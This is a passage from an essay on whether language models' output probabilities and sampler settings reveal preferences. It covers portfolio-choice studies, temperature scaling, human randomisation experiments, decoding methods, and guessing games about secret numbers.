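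They did badly on features that shouldn't matter. For a single comparison, a label-invariance index of 0.836 corresponds to a 58–42 split between identical portfolios, and an index near zero means that almost all the probability goes to one label. Buchanan and Foster call this harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. But their own follow-up found that the order of the options can also change which of two different portfolios a model picks. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. When a higher return came with more risk, the models with public weights picked the same position in both orders for 14% of pairs, and for 42% of pairs with nearly equal fitted utilities.

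Every model had a positive $\beta$, from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. The difference is large enough to change decisions. For example, if one portfolio returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and another returns 14% with 40%, the formula scores the riskier one higher if $\beta$ is below 0.005. It therefore predicts that Qwen ranks the riskier portfolio first and Ministral the safer one.

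The wording of the prompt also changed the estimates. In a compact, table-like version of the question, the $\beta$ of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. The estimates for Gemma 4 31B stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings, so a stable risk attitude describes some of these models better than others.

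### What the proof leaves open

A network that labels photographs also ends in a softmax. If it gives "cat" 73% and "dog" 27%, the same proof shows that it behaves as if it added Gumbel shocks to the utilities of the two labels and chose the label with the higher total. Nobody would conclude from this that the network prefers cats. Any list of positive probabilities, whether or not a network produced it, has a random utility representation at temperature 1, with the logarithm of each probability as the utility, so no result from a single prompt could count against such a representation.

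The evidence for preferences has to come from comparisons across prompts. Buchanan and Foster accept this. They point out that the ranking within a single prompt is automatically transitive, and they present the six conditions as restrictions that a model could fail. Their results on transitivity and monotonicity rule out many possibilities, including that the model chooses by label alone or re-ranks the portfolios arbitrarily from one menu to the next.

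They can't separate a preference from a judgement. A classifier trained to pick which of two clouds has more dots would give monotone, transitive and continuous answers, with most errors near ties. It would also satisfy the conditions in the lower half of the table if its designers had removed any position bias. Similarly, a language model trained on a lot of financial advice might be predicting which portfolio such texts recommend. Buchanan and Foster chose the portfolio menus where return trades off against risk because these have no correct answer in the abstract, but a model can still predict a conventional answer. Telling a learned judgement from a preference would take a different kind of evidence, such as whether the same attitude to risk guides the model's choices when it isn't evaluating investments.

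A further check is whether the assumed formula fits. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) argues that researchers should confirm that a fitted utility function predicts a model's choices before they read a risk attitude off it, and tries a wide range of functions, from linear utility to prospect theory. Buchanan and Foster fitted only the quadratic one. (They had a technical reason to want a value that changes in a straight line with $\beta$. With some standard alternatives, the gap between two lotteries shrinks towards zero as risk aversion grows, so that a very cautious chooser looks like an indifferent one.)

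For the models with public weights, the quadratic formula explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the logit gaps on the menus selected for the estimate, and 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random from the same grid. Part of the drop is expected, because the selected menus had larger differences to explain. The estimates of $\beta$ hardly changed, but $\kappa$ rose by 7% to 47% for all seven models, although the method assumes it is the same for every menu. This could happen if logit gaps grow less than proportionally with differences in value, in which case the logits aren't quite the utilities the formula describes.

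Buchanan and Foster also tried to install a preference by training Llama 3.1 8B further so that its logit gaps matched a chosen utility function, once with a target $\beta$ of 0.0001 and once with 0.0045. On new menus, the estimator returned 0.000087 and 0.00456, both close to their targets but several standard errors away. The experiment confirms that the estimator can recover a utility function from logits that contain one, and that such training generalises to unseen portfolios. It is weaker evidence about models without this training, because the training directly imposed the structure that the estimator is designed to measure.

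### Double the logits and double the temperature

Multiply every logit by 2 and run the model at twice the temperature. The probabilities don't change:

$$\frac{\exp(2z_i/2T)}{\sum_j \exp(2z_j/2T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Logits of 4 and 2 at temperature 2 give A 73% and B 27%, the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 1 at temperature 1. If two models differed only in this way, no user could tell them apart, yet treating logits as absolute utilities would imply that all of one model's preferences were twice as strong as the other's.

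Economists have the same problem when they study people. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire explains that choice data reveal only the product of the scale parameter and the utility function's coefficients, so researchers usually set the scale to 1, although the parameter still exists. If a model's weights are public, a researcher can see the logits and the temperature separately. But that doesn't settle which part of the ratio $\kappa/T$ is strength of preference and which is amount of noise, because choices depend only on the ratio.

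The scale estimates in the portfolio experiment need to be read with this in mind. $\kappa$ was 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from a tie, one extra unit of value takes Gemma's probability to about 81% and Llama's to 51%. It is tempting to say that Gemma has strong preferences about portfolios and Llama hardly any. Yet at a temperature of about 38, Gemma's odds between A and B would respond as weakly as Llama's do at 1, with the same weights and the same logits. (In practice most of its output would then be other tokens, so a researcher would have to look only at the runs that returned A or B.)

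Rescaling the logits doesn't change the risk parameter $\beta$. Doubling them doubles both slopes in the regression, and $\beta$ is the ratio of those slopes. It measures how much extra return makes up for extra risk, so a model is indifferent between the same portfolios at every temperature. Comparisons of preference strength *within* a model don't change either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a definition by the economist Gérard Debreu, in which the utility gap between $a$ and $b$ is larger than the gap between $c$ and $d$ if and only if people choose $a$ over $b$ with a higher probability than $c$ over $d$. Changing the temperature changes both probabilities but can't reverse their order.

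Three of the six test scores do depend on the scale. The index for irrelevant alternatives is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where $D$ is how far the third portfolio moves the log-odds between the other two. Gemma 4 31B had the worst score, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B the best, 0.920. If we treat these averages as single comparisons, they correspond to shifts of about 2.7 and 0.16 in log-odds. Dividing by $\kappa$ expresses the shifts in units of value, where one unit is worth a percentage point of return with the risk term held fixed. Gemma's shift is then worth about 1.8 points and Llama's about 4. By this rough measure, the irrelevant portfolio disturbed Llama more, and Llama scored better mainly because all its logit gaps are small. The label-invariance index has the same weakness, since a high enough temperature brings any model close to 50–50. Completeness depends on the scale too, because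 a high temperature spreads probability over tokens that aren't on the menu.

The scale of the logits doesn't account for all such failures. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of Llama towards the same $\beta$, with $\kappa$ set to 1, 2 and 4, and the index for irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. If the logits had only become four times as large, the last figure should have been about 0.80 by the same conversion. Training the model to separate the options more sharply seems to have also made its odds more fragile.

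Even the relative sizes of the gaps depend on the choice of the Gumbel distribution. With Thurstone's normally distributed shocks, the probabilities produced by logit gaps of 1 and 6 would imply utility gaps of 0.62 and 2.81 standard deviations of the noise, so the larger gap would be about four and a half times the smaller instead of six times. The order of the gaps and the position of the ties would not change. Buchanan and Foster are right that a researcher can read logits without assuming anything about shocks, but the researcher needs such an assumption to call the logits utilities.

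### Is the variability noise, or a wish to mix?

Random utility theory treats the less likely choice as a disturbance. Economists disagree about whether that is true of people. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes three explanations for why the same person chooses differently from the same options. The person's preferences may vary, they may make errors around a fixed preference, or they may want to randomise. Mark Machina suggested the third explanation in 1985.

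Standard expected utility theory rules out a strict preference for randomising, because a coin toss between two lotteries is worth the average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the better one. A cautious person might still prefer the coin toss. Suppose someone isn't sure how to evaluate two lotteries. By one standard the first is worth 10 and the second 4, and by another standard the values are reversed. If the person judges every option by its worst score, each lottery counts as 4. A coin toss between them is worth 7 by both standards, so the person prefers it to either lottery.

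*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Participants chose between lotteries for money. They first answered the same questions three times, spaced apart and without warning that the questions would repeat. Later, they answered each question three times in a row, knowing it would repeat. 90% changed their answer at least once when the repeats were spaced apart, and 71% did when the repeats were immediate. When participants could pay a small fee to choose by coin flip, 29% did so at least once. Nearly all the switching came on "hard" questions, where neither lottery was clearly better.

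Agranov and Ortoleva reasoned that tastes don't change in the seconds between two identical questions, and that someone who has just worked out an answer has no reason to work it out again. They concluded that switching must be deliberate, and 79% of those who reported switching said it was. But they acknowledge that this conclusion depends on their assumption about timing. A theory in which every question, even a repeated one, brings a new shock would predict the same switching.

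Agranov and Ortoleva had reported that differences in expected utility did little to predict who switched. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced this result to the design. The hard questions had very small utility differences and the easy ones had large differences, with nothing in between, so the labels "hard" and "easy" already captured the effect of utility. In a new experiment with many intermediate questions, utility differences predicted inconsistency well. People also chose to randomise more often when the options were nearly tied, but the proportions they picked explicitly didn't match how they divided their repeated choices. When a coin flip cost money, participants took it 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did.

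Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, used a more direct test. He let 900 people build a mixture of two lotteries, then offered them a choice between one of the originals and the mixture they had made. Anyone who built the mixture because it was the best option should put all the weight on it. Fewer than 15% of the mixtures fitted that prediction. About 75% fitted the view that the weights reflect a noisy preference for one of the originals. About half of all possible answers would fit this view, so the 75% is weaker evidence than it looks, but Adeney found that it was still well above what random answers would produce.

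Researchers still disagree about how much human switching is noise. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) repeated the original design with 109 students and different lotteries. Leaving aside questions with an obviously better answer, participants switched in 34% to 38% of cases when the repetitions were spaced and in 20% to 27% when they were consecutive. Manghi and colleagues regard the switching that remained in consecutive repetitions as deliberate. As in the original study, they assume that noise mostly disappears when people can see the repetition. Adeney's test doesn't need that assumption, so noise is the better-supported explanation for most human switching, though probably not all of it.

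Some of these explanations apply to language models better than others. If variability is noise around a fixed utility, then Buchanan and Foster are right that the 73–27 split reflects a preference for A and that sampling B is an error. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute the noise in people's choices to the brain's computation of values, whereas in a language model the noise comes from sampling after the network has finished computing, and whoever runs the model decides how large it is. Researchers also had to discover that people's errors cluster near ties, while for a model with a given pair of logits this follows from the softmax formula.

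The same numbers could instead describe a population like McFadden's. A language model learns from text by very many people, so a probability of 73% for A might mean that about 73% of the people who write in such a context would choose A, each without hesitation. A logit gap of 1 would then measure how much people disagree, not how strongly anyone, including the model, prefers A.

The wish to randomise can't be dismissed on mathematical grounds either, because the softmax has a second exact representation. Suppose a chooser selects the probabilities themselves, and values both a high average score and variety. Measure variety by entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal, and weight it by the temperature. The chooser then maximises

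$$\sum_i p_i z_i - T \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

over all sets of probabilities that add up to 1. At the maximum, $z_i - T\ln p_i$ must be the same for every option, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one to another would raise the total. So each $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, which is the softmax again. With logits of 2 and 1 at temperature 1, always choosing A scores 2.00, an even split scores 2.19, and 73–27 scores 2.31, the highest possible.

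This chooser wants the split, so choosing B isn't an error, and temperature measures its taste for variety. The two representations give identical probabilities for every menu and temperature, so we can't use logits or samples from ordinary choices to show that temperature is mere noise.

Agranov and Ortoleva's method of repeating a question can't help here, because the model computes the same logits in every fresh session. A researcher could instead use Adeney's method and offer the model a choice between A for certain and a lottery that yields A 73% of the time and B otherwise. If the model ranked A first, as most of Adeney's participants did with their own preferred lottery, the split would look like noise around a preference for A. If it consistently ranked the lottery first, under several wordings and in both orders, that would be some reason to think the model prefers the split itself.

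## Are the sampler's settings part of the model's disposition?

Whoever runs a language model chooses the temperature and the truncation, and the same weights behave differently under different choices. Users see only the output tokens. If a disposition is what a system would do under given conditions, the disposition to give an answer arguably belongs to the network and its decoding rule together, because the network itself only computes scores. Beckers (2025) comes close to this view in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, remarking that different settings "effectively correspond to different LLMs".

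The alternative is to treat the settings as conditions under which a disposition appears. Salt dissolves in water, but the water isn't part of the salt. On this view, the network in the two-option example has many dispositions: to answer A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, and always under greedy decoding. Both sides can accept all of these statements, but they disagree about whether one setting shows the model's preferences better than the others do.

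### A response with a probability of 0.001

The strongest practical reason for including the sampler is exposure to rare outputs. If a response has a probability of 0.001 in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.632,$$

or about 63%. It is 9.5% for 100 runs and 99.3% for 5,000. The rank of the response is the same throughout, so a researcher who records only the ranking would describe a model that runs once and a model that runs a million times in the same way.

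The settings matter at least as much as the number of runs. Suppose the response is a single token with one rival, which has the other 99.9%:

| Decoding rule | Chance in one run | Chance of at least one in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.99% | over 99.9% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 63% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Temperature 1 with top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |

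A company therefore needs to know its own settings to predict whether its users will ever see this response. It also needs to know the logits, because every figure in the table comes from the same pair.

### Keeling and Street's case for temperature 1

Keeling and Street regard the settings as a source of distortion. They write about a model's degree of confidence, but their argument also applies to preference. They reason that any degrees of confidence a model has are presumably encoded in its weights, whereas the user picks the temperature. Each temperature produces a different distribution of answers from the same weights, so the distribution can't be a reliable sign of what the weights encode. Truncation causes the same problem, because a top-p close to 0 makes almost any model's answers highly consistent.

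One suggestion is to sample at the temperature used in training, typically 1, without truncation. Sampling then follows the probabilities that the model learned.

The mathematics of training on text supports this. In a given context, suppose text continues with token $i$ in a fraction $q_i$ of cases. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so the average penalty is

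$$-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i,$$

which is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. If A follows 73% of the time, logits of 2 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.58 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same logits would incur 0.66. Training moves the probabilities at temperature 1 towards the frequencies in the text, and the probabilities at other temperatures have no such target.

The number 1 is still a convention. If developers had divided the logits by 2 during training, the network would have learned logits twice as large, and the matching temperature would be 2. The argument is for using the training temperature, whatever its value, so it holds against the earlier objection that doubling both the logits and the temperature changes nothing.

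Sampling at the training setting shows the model's predictions about text without distortion, but it doesn't show whether those predictions express confidence or preference. Similarly, Keeling and Street admit that they have no positive account of how a model's confidence would come to show up in the distribution of its answers.

### Models trained on their own samples

Developers usually follow the training on text with *reinforcement learning*. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. Generating these answers requires drawing tokens, which training on text does not, so developers have to choose sampler settings for reinforcement learning.

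Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, surveyed 123 reports and training recipes and found that the sampler settings used in training vary. Several software frameworks default to temperature 1 without truncation, but truncation is also common, and so are temperatures that the training step doesn't take into account.

Researchers disagree on whether temperature is part of the model's *policy*, the rule by which it picks the next token. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the policy at temperature 1 and treats samples drawn at any other temperature as coming from a different policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes the temperature in the formula that defines the policy. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) also adjusts the temperature during training, favouring values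 that make high-scoring answers more likely. It is hard to call the temperature external when the same rewards shape both it and the weights.

When developers do use temperature 1 without truncation, Keeling and Street's argument applies again, but for a new reason. Training has adjusted the weights so that samples drawn at this setting score well. The probabilities no longer estimate how often people write each token, which may be an improvement for a researcher interested in preferences.

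Other developers truncate and make the training step match. Wang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for its V3.2 model by recording which tokens the sampler had kept and computing probabilities over only those. If $S$ is the set of kept tokens, the probability of a token $y$ in that set is

$$\pi_S(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}.$$

The logits of the discarded tokens don't appear in this formula, so the reward doesn't directly change them (they can still change, because all logits depend on the same weights). If someone later samples from such a model without truncation, some of its output will be tokens that reinforcement learning never sampled in that context. By Keeling and Street's criterion, the truncated sampler is the non-arbitrary one for this model.

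If the sampler truncates and the training step ignores this, no setting matches the training, and the mismatch changes the weights. In the two-option example, a top-p of 0.7 means the sampler draws only A. Suppose every answer earns the same small bonus. With untruncated sampling, the bonus has no effect on average, because the updates from draws of B cancel those from draws of A. With truncation, training uses only draws of A and keeps raising A's logit relative to B's, even though B would earn the same bonus.

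Wang and colleagues found effects of this kind in a model with 2 billion parameters, sampled with top-p of 0.95 from the 20 most probable tokens. Their runs differed only in how training treated answers over the length limit. When training counted these answers as failures, the model's probabilities spread out, and when training ignored them, the probabilities became more concentrated. With untruncated sampling, the runs were indistinguishable. In a model with 9 billion parameters, two ways of correcting for the mismatch raised accuracy by more than 8 percentage points within ten training steps, but made no difference when the sampling was exact.

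Reinforcement learning gives a better reason to prefer the settings used in training, but it weakens the claim that those settings are temperature 1 and no truncation. The developer may also have trained the model on text at one setting and used another for reinforcement learning, and outsiders often don't know what those settings were.

Even "temperature 1 without truncation" doesn't specify one exact distribution, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can give different probabilities to the same tokens. Killian (2026) studies such cases in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The differences in log-odds have roughly the same spread however confident the model is. A hypothetical difference of 0.1 would move a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but one of 99% only to 99.1%, so these discrepancies matter most where a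 preference is weak.

### True chance or a random seed

If the sampler is part of the system that has the disposition, we also need to know where the sampler ends. Computers normally produce random-looking numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting value, the *seed*, which may come from the clock. To choose a token using one of these numbers, the sampler can add up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order and take the first token that brings the total above the number. In the two-option example, any number below 0.73 gives A.

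Beckers distinguishes two readings of this process. On the *literal* reading, the seed is part of the system, so whether the model would answer A or B on this occasion was already determined, and the 73% describes only our ignorance of the seed. On the *idealised* reading, the draw is truly random, and the 73% is a fact about the system.

The idealised and literal readings differ on what would have happened if the prompt had been different. Suppose a model gave A a probability of 0.73 and answered A, and another wording of the question would have split the probability evenly. On the idealised reading, the other wording would have produced A with a probability of 50%. On the literal reading, the program must have drawn a number below 0.73, since the answer was A. If it had used the same number for the other wording, the answer would have been A whenever that number was below 0.5, so the probability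 is 0.5/0.73, or about 68%.

Beckers prefers the idealised reading because the literal one makes irrelevant details matter. If the seed comes from the clock, the most likely answer to another prompt may depend on the day of the week, which isn't what people mean to ask about when they ask how a model responds to a prompt. Computer scientists already interpret programs that use random numbers in the idealised way, leaving out how the machine produces the numbers. The idealised reading is also convenient, because a researcher can find out how the model would have responded to another prompt by running it on that prompt, but Beckers doesn't count convenience as a reason in itself.

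For preferences, this suggests that someone who counts the temperature as part of the system can reasonably leave out the seed. Changing the temperature changes the distribution of answers, whereas changing the seed changes only individual answers. Without some such limit, the argument for including the sampler would also justify including the clock, and a model's disposition would be only what it did on one occasion. But Beckers is writing about alternative prompts, and says only in passing that different settings make different models. Taken strictly, that remark would mean that changing the temperature from 0.70 to 0.71 creates a new model.

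### How much the decoding rule changes

How much the settings matter in practice depends heavily on the task. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with the average of repeated samples at temperature 1 without truncation. The models date from 2024 or earlier. These are some of their scores:

| Model | Task | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
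| GPT-4-Turbo | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Programming | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Programming | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Technical requests | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | School mathematics | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Technical requests | 23.7 | 16.1 |

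The decoding rule makes little difference to scores on multiple-choice questions but often makes a large difference on code and mathematics. It can also change which of two models scores higher. On technical requests, Qwen2 scores slightly higher than Llama 3 with greedy decoding but lower with sampling.

Song and colleagues don't know why greedy decoding usually does better. A plausible reason is that errors accumulate over long answers. If sampling has a 1% chance of drawing a damaging token at each of 100 steps, only 37% of samples will contain none. Greedy decoding avoids unlikely draws by always choosing the most likely token, though that token can still be a bad one.

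One of their examples shows how unrepresentative a greedy answer can be. Manny has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. He can miss at most 4, since six classes at $10 each come to $60. Qwen2 gave this answer under greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 samples were wrong. Song and colleagues count the greedy answer as a success, but the model reached it by luck. It calculated that each of the ten classes costs $6, then subtracted that 6 from 10 as if it were a number of classes. A researcher who relied on greedy decoding would credit the model with an answer that it gives in about one sample in nine.

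In other cases the temperature hardly matters, because one answer is far more likely than the others. A token 10 logits above its only alternative has a probability of 99.995% at temperature 1 and 99.3% at temperature 2. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found signs of such near-certainty at temperature 1. They told models how many of 10 coin tosses had landed heads and asked them to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses. They then simulated 10 new tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, reported the result to the model, and repeated the process many times.

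If a model draws its predictions from a range of beliefs about coins, this process should settle into the same pattern wherever it starts. GPT-4o mini behaved as if it always repeated the observed proportion, so that 3 heads in 10 led to a prediction of 30 in 100. Such a process drifts until the simulated tosses are all heads or all tails, and then stays there. Starting from 3 heads in 10, it ends at all heads 30% of the time. Cui and Yu show that simple repetition would also produce the results at the two extremes that earlier researchers had interpreted as a belief that coins are completely biased.

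Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B settled into the same pattern from every starting point. When the task was to predict how long a man of a given age would live, every model did, including GPT-4o mini. Near-deterministic behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the question. Cui and Yu inferred this near-determinism from the outputs, and recording logits would have tested it more directly.

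### Sharpening a distribution, and whether it helps

Lower temperatures and truncation are meant to favour outputs to which the model assigns high probability. For answers of several tokens, ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, while *power sampling* raises the probability of each complete string to a power and rescales the results.

Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favour different answers. In the earlier two-label example, SUPPORTS had the more likely first token, but the whole string had a probability of 36%, compared with about 40% for REFUTES. At a temperature of 0.25, ordinary sampling would produce SUPPORTS about 61% of the time and REFUTES 38%, if we ignore the other possible first tokens. Power sampling with the corresponding power of 4 would produce REFUTES 59% of the time. A researcher who used these methods to remove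 noise and see what the model "really" favours would get opposite answers.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether favouring likelier strings makes answers more accurate, using eight decoding methods and six benchmarks. Across questions in the same benchmark, higher log-probability usually went with higher accuracy, most strongly in mathematics. The main exception was an instruction-following test, where models without further training showed the opposite pattern.

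But changing a method's settings to produce likelier strings lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at a low temperature. When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except in mathematics, where it was positive. Giving likelier answers more weight in a vote often did worse than counting each answer once.

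In their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Zenn and Geiping are more favourable to power sampling, writing that it "often" produces strings that are both likelier and more correct than those from the low-temperature baseline. They report many such cases in the full paper, but also too many exceptions for anyone to rely on the method across models and tasks.

The pattern concerns correctness rather than preference, but it is a reason for caution when inferring preferences from the log-probabilities of long answers. A preference is a comparison between answers to the same question, and in such comparisons the probability of the whole string was least informative about which answer was right. This may be partly because that probability also depends on wording and length.

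### Why the most probable string can be unrepresentative

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses, which statisticians call the *mode*, is 100 heads. Its probability is only about $6.5 \times 10^{-23}$. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, so the mode describes the coin's behavior poorly.

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem before today's chatbots. Translation systems used *beam search*, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable. Beam search can miss the most probable complete translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search. Adding a token never raises a string's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

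Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, beam search scored 30.3 and exact search scored 2.1. Stahlberg and Byrne attributed this to the model, which "often prefers an empty translation". Beam search had worked well only because it failed to find the most probable translation.

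Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the fault lay in judging the model by its mode, the single most probable output. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 untruncated samples for each sentence. On sentences set aside from the training data, the empty translation appeared among the samples for only 7% to 29% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For those inputs, about 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty on average.

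For long outputs, rank alone is weak evidence of what a model tends to do, because a string that appears about once in 1,000 samples can still rank first. If the empty translation has a probability of 0.001 and a million other translations share the rest equally, the empty translation is about a thousand times as probable as any other. In the exposure example, a response with the same probability ranked last.

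Eikema and Aziz also found that samples matched human translations better than beam search did in length and, in most cases, in word choice and word order. They call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because the most probable translations together account for so little of the total probability. But single samples scored lower on a measure of translation quality, averaging 22.4 on newly collected test sentences against 28.6 for beam search. A third method, which drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar to the others, scored 28.8. An empty translation does badly under this rule because it resembles nothing else in the set. The method uses the distribution to find what the likely translations have in common, which can't be learned from the mode or a single sample.

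More or better training wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and training data in which one example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives each bad text a probability of $10^{-13}$ and each good abstract less than $10^{-30}$. Its mode, the single most probable output, is therefore a bad text, although sampling would produce one only once in a trillion runs. In their tests, the mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts given to LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. LLaMA-7B's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer.

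Short forced choices between labels such as A and B avoid this difficulty because there are few options and one usually has much of the probability. The ranking is therefore a better summary for these choices than for sentences.

Yoshida and colleagues also describe a case where the mode does better than samples, even for long texts. Suppose a model has learned from 100-word stories in which each word independently has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Its samples contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The mode, which is the most probable story, has no errors because the correct spelling is the most likely choice at every word. The correct spelling is like the fixed preference that some psychologists attribute to people, and the misspellings are like the occasional errors people make in acting on it.

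## Has a model chosen anything before a token is drawn?

If we treat a sample as a noisy report of a preference, we assume that the preference existed before the draw. A guessing game tests that assumption. A user tells a model to pick a secret number from one to ten and reply only "DONE", then asks questions about the number, and finally asks what it was. A person who says "done" has normally already picked a number.

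### The secret object and the secret number

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss the game 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot playing the first role doesn't commit to an object at the start. It generates answers that fit its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. They describe the remaining objects as "in superposition", meaning that the model has a distribution over them and hasn't settled on one.

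Shanahan and colleagues' test is to give up guessing, ask the chatbot to name the object, and then have it regenerate its reply. If it sometimes names a different object that also fits every earlier answer, the reply can't be a report of an object fixed at the start. In a footnote, they add that the problem is easy to overcome, for example by letting the model write its choice in a monologue hidden from the user.

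Forum users debating the same puzzle about ChatGPT raised greedy decoding as a complication. If the model writes both players' lines with greedy decoding, the number it will reveal is settled as soon as it announces that it is ready. But a human player could still change the number by asking different questions, so it isn't settled the way a secret number should be.

The forum post *There is no one there* tried this with Mistral and Claude Opus 4.6. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the author could replay a conversation up to the first question and ask a different question instead. Mistral's answer put its number above fifty in one version and at fifty or below in the other. The post concludes that Mistral wasn't describing an inner state when it said it had chosen a number, and argues that such models aren't conscious. A commenter objected to the argument about consciousness, saying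 that a conscious person with amnesia who read in a transcript that they had picked a number yesterday couldn't continue the game consistently either.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, used repeated sampling instead. They gave models a conversation in which the assistant had already said that it had thought of a number from 1 to 10, then asked "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" 200 times, and did the same for the other nine numbers. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, then

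$$\sum_{n=1}^{10} P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{``Is it } n\text{?''}) = 1,$$

whether the number varies from run to run or is always the same. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, because they almost always said no. One version of GPT-4o came close to the target with 1.085, but this looks like a coincidence, since its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

### Identical tokens give identical states

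Shkolnikov gives a more general argument, which doesn't depend on how any particular model plays. It rests on the same fact as his case against trusting a single sampled answer: the same context always puts the network in the same state. Let $x$ be the tokens so far, $f(x)$ the state, and $g$ whatever function would read a chosen number off the state. The number is then

$$c = g(f(x)),$$

which is the same in every run with the same $x$. In the guessing game, the instruction and the reply "DONE" are identical every time. If one run later ends in 3 and another in 7, the difference must have arisen after "DONE", so neither number was a choice that the model had made in that run and was keeping secret.

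The argument applies to all the tokens in the context, including any that the user can't see. A reasoning model can write "I'll pick 4" in its hidden reasoning, and if later turns keep that text, two runs with the same visible transcript can have different secret numbers. Even without hidden text, a model that writes its own acknowledgement might sample "Ready" in one run and "OK, got one" in another, and could in principle compute a different number from each. Shkolnikov excluded this possibility by having his program write "DONE" itself. Rounding differences between servers could also make nominally identical states differ slightly, although a network would have to amplify those differences a great deal for them to determine the number.

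But the argument doesn't rule out a number that is the same in every run. A network could compute 7 whenever it reads this instruction and refer back to it later. The same gap appears in a proof by Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose both "cake" and "cave" fit the transcript of a Hangman game, and the player guesses K. The host must accept K if the word is "cake" and reject it if the word is "cave". A host that sees only the transcript gives the same distribution of replies in both cases, so it can't always be right. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such host can keep the word secret and also answer consistently. But the proof shows only that the host can't do this for every word that might have been picked. A program that always uses "cake" could do both.

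In practice, the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested had no such fixed word. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular one of five candidates that fitted the transcript. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Four open models passed in 2% to 12% of games when they saw only the public transcript, and in 82% to 98% when they also kept their private reasoning from earlier turns. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, keeping the reasoning helped less reliably, with pass rates between 16% and 82%.

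### What a context can settle in advance

Other experiments have found choices inside networks before the relevant token appears. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave models prompts that allowed many topics. Models with further training had mostly settled on a topic before the first token of the reply, but base models had not. Starting the reply on a different topic made the models with further training less certain about the tokens that followed.

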